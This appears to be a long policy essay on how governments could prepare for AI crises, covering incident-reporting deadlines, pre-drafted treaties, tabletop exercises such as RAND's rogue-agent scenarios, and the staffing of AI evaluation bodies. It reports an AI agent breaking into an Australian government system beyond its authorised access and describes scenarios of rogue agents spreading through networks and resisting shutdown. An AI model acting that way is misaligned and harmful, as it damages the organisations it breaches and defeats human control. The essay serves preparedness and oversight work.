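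CNAS proposes making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the lead agency for AI risks, and having the National Security Council and the White House science office lead a working group on AI and national security. This may work well for making policy, but in an emergency all three bodies could think they are in charge. Participants in Crimson Contagion had similar trouble when only two bodies were involved.

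The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI emergencies, notes that California, New York and the EU require developers to report incidents, but that no US federal plan governs what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The EU can also order a recall under Article 93. These measures are useful parts of a response, but they largely leave open who leads it. If Grundy and Sadler are right about China, neither the UK nor any EU country had a dedicated national plan when they wrote, before the Medicare breach came to light.

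In December 2025, Australia decided to handle AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. After the Medicare breach, the government ordered a rapid review. The review's *Terms of Reference*, from the prime minister's department, covered reporting thresholds, escalation pathways, and agencies' roles. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It promised a new AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The headline measures did not include a dedicated AI crisis plan.

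The government published the recommendations but kept the review's findings secret, and the prime minister suggested this was for national security. Some secrecy is justified if the findings describe weaknesses in government networks. But the UK's experience with Exercise Cygnus suggests that secrecy will make it harder for agencies outside the review to correct their own procedures.

### Reporting deadlines

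A deadline for reporting usually starts when the developer discovers an incident. Suppose OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach on 12 August, the latest date possible, and each of the following deadlines had applied:

| Deadline | Where it comes from | Latest date for a report | Days sooner than 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days | California's SB 53, for most critical incidents | 27 August | 14 |
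| 5 days | EU Code of Practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | 24 |
| 72 hours | New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 15 August | 26 |
| 48 hours | A stricter rule, for comparison | 14 August | 27 |
| 24 hours | SB 53, if death or serious injury is imminent | 13 August | 28 |

Any of these would have brought the report forward by at least two weeks. Shortening the deadline from 72 hours to 24 would have saved only two more days, compared with the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach and the nine days the news took to reach the prime minister's office. Two days can matter if the hazard is still growing, but a government would gain more by fixing how it handles incoming reports than by shortening the deadline.

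California's law would probably not have required a report of the Medicare breach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, one through tampering with or theft of a model's weights and the other through loss of control. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, and the Medicare breach fell far below the law's thresholds. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, whereas the Medicare agent bypassed the defences of someone else's website. The Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the definition too.

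In response to opposition, legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. This spares companies from reporting trivial incidents, but it also means that reports in those categories come only after harm has occurred. A report under SB 53 goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it on but has no particular reason to know whom to contact in a foreign government, such as Australia's.

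New York's deadline and the EU's might not have helped either. Officials rated the Medicare breach low-impact, so OpenAI could have argued it wasn't "serious" enough for the five-day limit. The EU's shortest deadline, two days, applies to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

Companies object to very short reporting deadlines because they don't yet know what has happened. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave this reason for the company's delay and then told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A law can address this objection by requiring a short notice at once and a full account later. SB 53 already lets developers amend a report, so its 15-day deadline for the first one seems generous.

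The volume of reports is a harder problem. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents acted in ways nobody intended. If developers had to report every such case within a day, officials would receive mostly minor reports, because serious incidents are rare, and might overlook a serious one. A sensible rule would require a quick report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside system, and a monthly summary of lesser misbehaviour. In either case, the developer should tell the affected organisation directly.

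A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs after the attack on Hugging Face, and by October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach on its own. A less diligent developer would have had nothing to report and so would have missed no deadline. The EU's code tries to reduce this problem by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. Neither measure would make a company search its records, so a reporting law needs a separate duty to monitor.

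Australia has not yet set a deadline for reporting AI incidents. Its review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date. The prime minister said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would specify how companies must notify the government.

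### Agreements drafted in advance

An incident that crosses borders needs decisions by several governments, which usually negotiate slowly. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends drafting treaties and agreements before a crisis so they are ready to use. Its main example is a plan to phase out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The United States led the work on a full draft years before other countries were ready to accept it. When there was enough political support in 2016, governments could adopt the Kigali Amendment relatively quickly.

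For this to work, countries have to agree early on the scope, the main obligations and the wording. They can leave the most contentious questions, such as who pays and how much sovereignty each country gives up, until they approve the agreement. The draft should also have separate parts, so that governments can use the ones that fit the crisis. Chatham House adds that existing institutions should enforce the agreement where possible, since new ones take time to set up.

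The Kigali example supports part of this argument, because it shows that a draft can survive for years and save work later, but the phase-out was not a response to an emergency that might be over within a week. The questions governments postpone are also the most likely to delay approval. Arrangements that need no new treaty may therefore be more useful in the first days of a crisis. Chatham House suggests that UN bodies could write their own protocols for cross-border AI incidents, and that the international network of AI safety institutes could host teams of experts ready to help an allied government.

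Chatham House wants domestic emergency powers that take effect automatically when set conditions are met, with judicial limits and a strict duty of transparency. These could include powers to restrict an AI system temporarily, demand data quickly and open international channels. Opening a channel suits an automatic trigger because a false alarm would mostly waste a few officials' time.

Governments also need a private way to talk during a crisis, like the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel works only if both sides have decided which incidents to report and who will answer. A common severity scale would help them understand each other, but the channel could be valuable even without one. Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days to discover that they were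 investigating the same attack, even though both companies were in the same country and had no reason to suspect each other. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might spend those days preparing to retaliate, unless somebody in Washington could tell them whose agent it was and that its developer was shutting it down.

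## Tabletop exercises of AI crises

Governments can hold tabletop exercises to look for weaknesses in a crisis channel or an emergency plan before a real incident. Participants play the decision-makers and talk through an invented crisis. RAND, a research organisation, has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*.

### How an exercise runs

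In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes an emergency to a group and asks what they would do. The facilitator then adds news, called an inject, that makes the problem harder. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* gives an example from the energy industry, in which the chief information officer is stuck in a lift.

RAND's Day After AGI exercises last two hours and require no preparation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Ten to 16 participants usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future.

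In the first turn, an expert briefs the participants on intelligence reports and public news. They ask questions, discuss the options their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend a course to the president. In the second turn, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis. A notetaker records what information the participants wanted, what they wished the government could do, and which plans they thought should already have existed. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from groups that played the same scenario.

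RAND writes both turns beforehand, so participants never find out whether their first decision would have worked. In other games, a facilitator or a set of rules determines what follows from each move. The players' choices then matter more, but the outcome also depends on the facilitator's view of the world.

### What two hours of talking can show

Tabletop exercises are good at finding missing powers, information and contacts, and these findings don't depend on how realistic the scenario is. For example, if no participant knows which official may order a shutdown, someone can check afterwards who has that power, or whether anyone does.

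Tabletop exercises are much worse at showing what is likely. The designers chose the crisis, so the exercise is no evidence of how probable it is, and it is only weak evidence of what a real cabinet would do. If four groups out of four make the same choice, the true share of groups that would choose it could be as low as 0.05^(1/4), or 47 percent, at 95 percent confidence, even if the four were a random sample of everyone who might have to decide in a real crisis. With ten groups out of ten, the lower limit is 74 percent.

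Tabletop exercises also can't show how long a response would take. In one RAND scenario, about a week passes between the two turns, but participants skip it. Hugging Face and OpenAI took four days to discover that they were investigating the same attack, and a delay of that length could fall entirely within the skipped week. Carrying out a decision takes no time either, because participants only have to say, for example, that they are disconnecting a data centre.

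Exercises also largely skip detection, since participants in a crisis exercise already know that something is badly wrong. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such warning on 27 June 2026, when they decided that their agents' behaviour did not justify stopping the test run.

### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on exercises in which four groups faced an attack by rogue AI agents. RAND ran the exercises over two months, starting in spring 2025.

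In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Countries around the world report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the government confirms that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

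All four groups spent much of the first turn trying to work out who had done it, because the best responses were incompatible:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
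| Rogue AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, together with other countries | Essential partner |

The participants also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. By the threshold formula, these are the right steps to start with, because disconnecting a suspect data centre is justified at a much lower probability than going to war. But "no-regret" is too strong a term, since a data centre may be running a hospital's systems, and participants admitted that they didn't know which infrastructure to unplug or how to do it safely.

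Participants didn't know whether more attacks were coming, which pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive action. They also wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy, and participants in two groups asked how the public would react. Once participants knew that AI agents were responsible, they wanted to understand what the agents were trying to achieve and how to communicate with them.

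Every group wanted to shut down only the machines most at risk, but participants thought the US government was poorly equipped to do this. The government would need to know which robots and control systems were in use and be able to reach the companies that made and ran them, including some abroad. Some participants wanted physical switches built into the machines, since an agent that controls a robot's software could ignore a command to stop. Every group also wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Suggestions ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

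For the future, the groups wanted quick analysis of AI models and attacks, probably with help from the AI companies, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone networks, so officials would need another way to talk to each other. All the groups wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI to be set up before any crisis. The channel that Washington announced in September 2026 may now serve this purpose.

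They also wanted playbooks for shutting down infrastructure, organising international cooperation, developing AI for cyberdefence during an attack, and deciding what force to use against an opponent that exists mainly as software. The groups that discussed public messaging agreed that they needed a plan but disagreed about its content. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the response depended on. A government would do better to debate this before a crisis.

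### Cyber Surprise and RAND's other scenarios

A newsletter article, *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, describes six sessions that RAND held in 2025 on a crisis with China. In the scenario, US intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can find and fix software flaws. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks as the system closes the holes they had used. Cyberattacks then hit US banks, factories and telecommunications, while others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to the Chinese government, but the culprit could also be an AI outside its operators' control or a third party exploiting the confusion.

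Many participants argued for escalating by sabotaging the Chinese system or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it was lost, and some suggested stealing the model. They argued for this even though they didn't know who was behind the attacks, how capable the Chinese system was, or how far comparable American models had progressed. They again complained that nobody had prepared playbooks, in this case for protecting infrastructure, limiting economic damage and coordinating with allies.

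Participants in both Robot Insurgency and Cyber Surprise were uncertain who the attacker was. In Robot Insurgency, they wanted to know who was responsible before choosing among incompatible responses. In Cyber Surprise, they were ready to act on a guess because they thought an advantage was about to expire. In a crisis like Cyber Surprise, an agreed list of actions that officials may not take until they have established who is responsible might be as valuable as a trigger for acting sooner.

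RAND has published findings from several other scenarios:

| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What participants found hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year; a US company then claims it has AGI and asks for government support | Judging whether the technical claims were true and how much time they had |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic; others race to acquire similar weapons | Judging how much AI changes the threat and when to escalate |
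| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits anger about AI and job losses, then attacks AI infrastructure | Telling protest, foreign influence and sabotage apart |

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. People who define AGI differently can therefore disagree about whether there is an emergency, even if they accept the same facts.

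*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the groups, with 119 participants in total, gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to decide who was responsible and how to respond "within useful time frames". State and local officials might face a crisis first and have to act without clear communication with federal agencies.

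RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which draws on 26 games on economic disruption, recommends emergency fiscal tools that legislators authorize in advance and that take effect automatically once job losses from AI cross a threshold. This resembles the parametric triggers of pandemic finance and would face the same measurement problem. Unemployment figures arrive late and don't show which jobs people lost because of AI.

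### Three European cabinets

The clearest request for triggers came from Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

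In one exercise, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards for anyone to download, so pressure on the first company is no longer enough.

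Participants spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem instead of responding. They concluded that governments should agree in advance on the thresholds at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. International negotiations were too slow to help. National agencies had never assessed how exposed their critical systems were to such attacks, so ministers couldn't tell which to protect first.

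It is much easier to agree that a threshold should exist than to choose one. A threshold based on the number of attacks might be met constantly as AI makes attacks easier, while one based on damage could be met too late, as the capital trigger was for US banks. A government could use a low threshold for convening ministers and a higher one for restricting a model. If ministers met automatically once attackers had disabled, say, two hospitals in a week, they wouldn't have to argue about whether to meet, though they could still disagree about what to do.

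### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a longer game in which players compete to develop AI over several fictional years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which lasted almost 200 hours in total. Most had 8 to 12 participants, although those at conferences had up to 60.

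The players form four teams, two for countries and two for technology companies. In each turn, a team devises two policy actions to take and decides where to direct its AI research. All teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others are doing, and they can keep some moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens. The most advanced technology on the game's technology tree is an AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

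The companies raced each other in most games. Players running companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Teams tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying the most advanced AI. Several teams often reached that level of AI at the same time. Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events.

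Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when a government imposed it, for instance by nationalizing a company or partnering with one. Teams often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down. Government policy was mostly slow and reactive. Yet the games that ended well almost always required rivals to coordinate. Over the years, the facilitators became more worried that a race could lead to war.

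The three facilitators acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. They helped design the game, decided the results of players' moves and then wrote the paper. They also exchanged experiences throughout, so their recollections aren't independent. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on memory and some client reports for the rest. Participants mostly came through word of mouth, from circles already interested in AI risk.

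The rules may also explain some of the results. The game sets up a race from the start, so it can't show whether one would develop otherwise. The designers limited each team to two policy actions per turn to make attention scarce, so governments in the game may be slow partly because the rules let them do so little. The results on cooperation are more informative, since players were free to make agreements and still found them hard to trust.

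### Officials, soldiers and companies

The Institute for Security and Technology held an exercise in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants received ambiguous intelligance about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference and signs that China might have achieved AGI. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes a participant, Peter Huang, as saying there was "nothing in place—no plan, no manual" for any of it. He also thought it seemed impossible to write a manual that covered every threat. A government could still decide in advance who convenes whom and who may contact the company, because neither depends much on the threat.

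In June 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyberdefence agency, held the first joint exercise between US officials and AI companies. More than 50 experts, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, spent four hours at a Microsoft office working through a cyberattack that involved an AI system. CISA kept the details secret. An official told Axios that the exercise helped the agency learn whom to contact at the companies, and the companies learn whom to contact in government (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*).

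This was useful, but only to those involved. Two years later, OpenAI sent its report of the Medicare breach to a public inbox in Australia. A contact list drawn up in Virginia is unlikely to have included the security staff of an Australian welfare agency.

The US Army held an exercise with executives from 14 technology companies, set during a crisis in the Pacific in 2027. In the scenario, an enemy uses AI to launch repeated cyberattacks that adapt to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people can respond. The executives took turns suggesting what to do, and officers questioned them. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that the Army planned to buy some AI tools quickly and test them in two cyberdefence units. The Army also began working on a policy for how much freedom to give AI agents in different situations, with more autonomy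 in war than in peacetime.

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise for members of two House committees. The members played the US government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*. Defense One (2026) describes what is apparently the same event, with scenarios that included stolen credentials, interference with logistics, and attackers tricking an AI system into following malicious instructions. Organisers sent reporters out of the room so that lawmakers could speak candidly. This probably improved the discussion, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence of what the lawmakers decided.

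AI companies also run their own crisis exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* cites an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, telecommunications or power. One concern is how to educate Congress after such an event. OpenAI confirmed that its teams hold preparedness exercises. Because these exercises are private, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's include a decision like the one its staff got wrong in June.

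### Where the players lost time

Participants struggled with attribution in Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise and Societal Warfare, and the Hugging Face breach has since supported this finding. Better forensic tools would help. So would a quick way for a victim to ask every frontier developer whether the attacking agents were theirs, because a developer's records may show this even when the victim's do not.

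Players tended to hesitate when their options conflicted or when they couldn't tell whether they were in a crisis, as in the European exercises. They sometimes rushed to act before they were certain because they expected to lose an advantage, as in Cyber Surprise. Deciding in advance which steps can be taken without attribution would reduce the delay caused by conflicting options without encouraging rash escalation. Where the difficulty is recognizing a crisis, a threshold for convening ministers might be enough.

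Governments depended on the developer for information in the European exercises and in Two Moonshots, and RAND's economic games also led to the recommendation that governments should be able to evaluate frontier models themselves. Australian officials depended on OpenAI in the same way after the Medicare breach. Even an honest developer can be slow to provide information, because it may have to investigate first. A government can't easily replace the developer's account, since the most important records are on the company's machines, but it can at least decide beforehand which records it will ask for and who is qualified to read them.

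Coordination between offices also took time. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) describes a NATO exercise on attacks that combined cyber, physical and information operations. An observer noted that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Some participants joined from their home countries and struggled to synchronize their responses across time zones. This made the exercise more realistic than one with everybody at the same table.

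### Who writes the story, and who turns up

Critics can object that designers write their conclusions into the scenario. Robot Insurgency is open to this objection because its first turn deliberately hides the attacker's identity, so it is unsurprising that participants thought attribution was important. RAND also chose to emphasize loss of control. But as far as one can tell, the designers didn't simply write in the participants' judgement that the responses to different attackers would be mutually exclusive.

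The Army exercise has a more serious version of the problem. Its premise was that AI attacks outpace human defenders, and officers left thinking that AI defenders may need more autonomy. Technology executives proposed the solutions, and the Army planned to choose tools industry had already developed. The advice may be sound, but an exercise with that premise and those participants was unlikely to produce a different answer.

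The designers' best reply is that the aim is "not prediction but preparedness", as Rich Girven of RAND writes. A fire drill can reveal a locked exit without predicting where a fire will start. This defends using exercises to find gaps, but not every recommendation that comes out of them. If all the scenarios are about cyberattacks, participants will ask for cyberdefence, and a government that relied on their requests might neglect something nobody had thought to simulate. Participants also don't have to pay for the capabilities they request or give up others to get them.

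Most of these scenarios also feature a real and serious danger, so players get little practice recognizing a false alarm or ending a response. Like nuclear drills, AI exercises could include minor events, such as an alarming report that turns out to come from a faulty test.

Self-selection is another weakness. Current or former US officials took only 17 of the 50 places filled in Robot Insurgency, and one group of 12 had a single official. RAND looked for people whose work involved AI or national security and also took recommendations from those it had invited. In at least 10 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training for it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the play more realistic. It probably did for the moves of companies, but less so for those of governments, whose leaders may know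 little about AI.

Self-selection weakens some findings more than others. If people who study AI policy can't name a plan for a rogue agent, less informed ministers probably can't either, so that finding is fairly reliable. But people who already worry about AI may be quicker to suspect a rogue agent, or keener to cooperate with China, than a real cabinet would be, so their choices are weak evidence of what a government would do.

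### Timing a response and changing a plan

None of these exercises has produced a published measurement of response time. RAND's format could hardly produce one, since the discussion lasts two hours however urgent the crisis is. "Within useful time frames" is a judgement about the players' discussion, not a timed result. Companies that run cybersecurity exercises sometimes measure performance better. Hurley cites advice to define success beforehand with measures such as response time and correct escalation, but also quotes a researcher who complains that many organisations end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" with no measurable results.

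There is limited evidence that exercises have changed plans. CISA used its 2024 exercise to improve its contacts and to inform a playbook on AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025. The Army's planned purchases and its policy on autonomous agents are also concrete results, although they concern fighting a war with AI more than containing the Army's own AI. The Institute for Security and Technology said its exercise would inform further research on loss of control, and its 2026 warning levels are presumably one result. But no government has publicly adopted an escalation threshold for AI and credited it to one of these exercises.

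Smith and colleagues propose a way to learn more. RAND could run Robot Insurgency again and give participants the ability to trace an attack, or a finished playbook to criticize. If it gave a playbook to some groups and not to others, at random, it could measure whether the playbook helped. Suppose half the groups without one agree on a response within 30 minutes, compared with 80 percent of the groups with one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, RAND would need about

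(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36

groups of each kind. That is far more than the four it ran in 2025, but not impossible for an organisation that drew on 26 games for a single report, RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*. Finding more than 700 suitable players would be the hard part. RAND would also have to keep the scenario fixed, whereas it made small changes between the runs in 2025 to sharpen the discussion.

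Even this would measure only how fast people reach a decision in a room. To time the rest of the response, a government would need an unannounced drill that uses its real phones and inboxes. An official could send a clearly marked test report late on a Friday and record when someone reads it, when it reaches a person who can judge it, and when that person reaches someone with the power to act. The developer could time how long its engineers take to stop a test copy of a model. A test message could have exposed the slow inbox at Services Australia before OpenAI's report arrived.

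## Monitoring and technical staff that take years to build

A drill can measure how long a report takes to reach someone who can judge it only if the government employs such a person. Triggers also depend on qualified staff, because an official who can't tell a faulty test from a dangerous model will learn little from a score on a weapons test. The staff who interpret the score need a say in what happens next, or even a correct reading will have no effect.

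Both problems appeared in Washington in 2026. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to carry out large cyberattacks mostly on its own, the White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that weeks later the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

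In June the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates frontier models, had access to Anthropic's newer model and seems to have tested it days before the Commerce Department restricted it. But according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the results had little apparent influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among people close to the president. Neither federal agencies nor developers have a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

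### What has to exist beforehand

A government that wants to act on a trigger needs at least five things:

| Capacity | What it is for | Why it takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Testing before release and during an incident | Developers have to agree, or a law has to oblige them |
| Evaluators | Telling a dangerous ability from a faulty test | Few people can do the work, and industry pays them more |
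| Knowledge of large computing clusters | Finding the machines that run a model, and checking what else they run | Owners keep it private, and engineers still have to develop some of the monitoring equipment |
| Secure communications | Reaching developers and allies when an attacker may be reading ordinary networks | Both ends need equipment and cleared staff |
| A roster of cleared experts | Extra help within hours | Background checks can take months |

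Evaluators also need money for computing. The UK's AI Security Institute has warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). An underfunded institute could therefore run the right test and still get a score too low to set off a trigger.

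A signed access agreement or a secure phone line is still useful when models are ten times as capable, but a test may not be. The Institute for Progress expects evaluation suites to run for many years before they need major updates, which would let engineers move on to other work. That seems optimistic, since METR's tasks were already too short to measure GPT-5.6 Sol properly. An institute will probably have to keep rebuilding its tests for as long as models improve.

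### The UK institute

The UK founded its institute in 2023, and it began evaluating frontier systems that November, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that housed it, reports that by the spring of 2026, a little over two years later, the institute had tested more than 30 models, signed access agreements with the major developers and grown to over 100 technical staff.

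The UK hired people who had already done similar work elsewhere. Its AI Security Institute lists leaders who came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Training its own senior evaluators would presumably have taken longer.

The institute's funding did not keep growing with the technology. In October 2025 the government planned to give it £66 million for that financial year and £60 million for each of the next four, which DSIT (2025) described as enough to maintain current operations. A year later, after the summer's breaches, the government added £120 million, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports. If the institute spends this evenly over the last three years of the plan, its budget will rise to £100 million a year.

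The same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit fills a gap, because testing models before release is a different job from working out what an agent has done to a hospital's network. But the money came after the incidents, and the unit will need time to hire.

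### The US centre

The US set up its institute in the same year as the UK. In November 2024 the two institutes published a joint evaluation of an Anthropic model, and the US body later assessed models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Trump administration renamed the US institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

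The centre received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This was about half a percent of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, based on figures in a letter from members of Congress (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). Comparisons with the UK institute's funding vary because the centre also has a $10 million loan spread over two years. Transformer counts half the loan, which brings the centre's 2026 budget to about $15 million, and puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times as much. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* counts only the $10 million and puts it at about eight times. Transformer also reports that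 the UK institute has more than three times the staff.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its job and $84 million for all of it. The estimate assumes about $350,000 for each technical employee, including benefits and support. It adds 10 percent to staff costs for other overheads, and then 18 percent of the new total for contractors and computing. One person therefore costs

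$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000.

At that rate, $10 million pays for 22 people and $84 million for about 185. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027. A House bill would authorize $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

In 2026 the centre also had problems that more money wouldn't have solved. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. In October CNA reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House (*CNA's US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

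Moving evaluators closer to the head of government is not necessarily bad. The UK institute also moved in 2026, to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. If the US centre had been that close to the decision in June, somebody might have asked whether older models could write the same demonstration. Unlike the UK institute, the US centre no longer publishes, so outsiders can't check whether political advisers have softened or ignored its findings.

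### The EU office

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. It began hiring people before then. The OECD dates the decision that created the AI Office to 24 January 2024, about six months before the Act entered into force and two and a half years before the office could fine the provider of a general-purpose model.

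Even with that lead, hiring was slow. In May 2024 the Commission planned for more than 140 staff (Law Society of Ireland, *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*). Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* later reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of that year, but that nobody had yet been appointed to lead the safety unit. In 2026 the Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*). The office had therefore reached its original target in about two years but had not grown much beyond it.

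The staff who matter most for an emergency are in two units, one for compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. The EU AI Office (2026) was still advertising for staff in July, a month before the powers began. At the start, the two units had 71 people between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If all the new posts are filled, the units will have about 111 people, some of whom will work on other parts of the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

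### Auditors who don't exist yet

Governments can also rely on private auditors, but they have to decide who counts as one. In September 2026 California passed one law on independent organisations that verify AI systems and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Governor Newsom then ordered his officials to speed up the work. According to Asianet Newsable, the state has to publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027. Organisations can't show that they meet the criteria until the state publishes them, so the first approvals will come later. In Illinois, audits begin in 2028.

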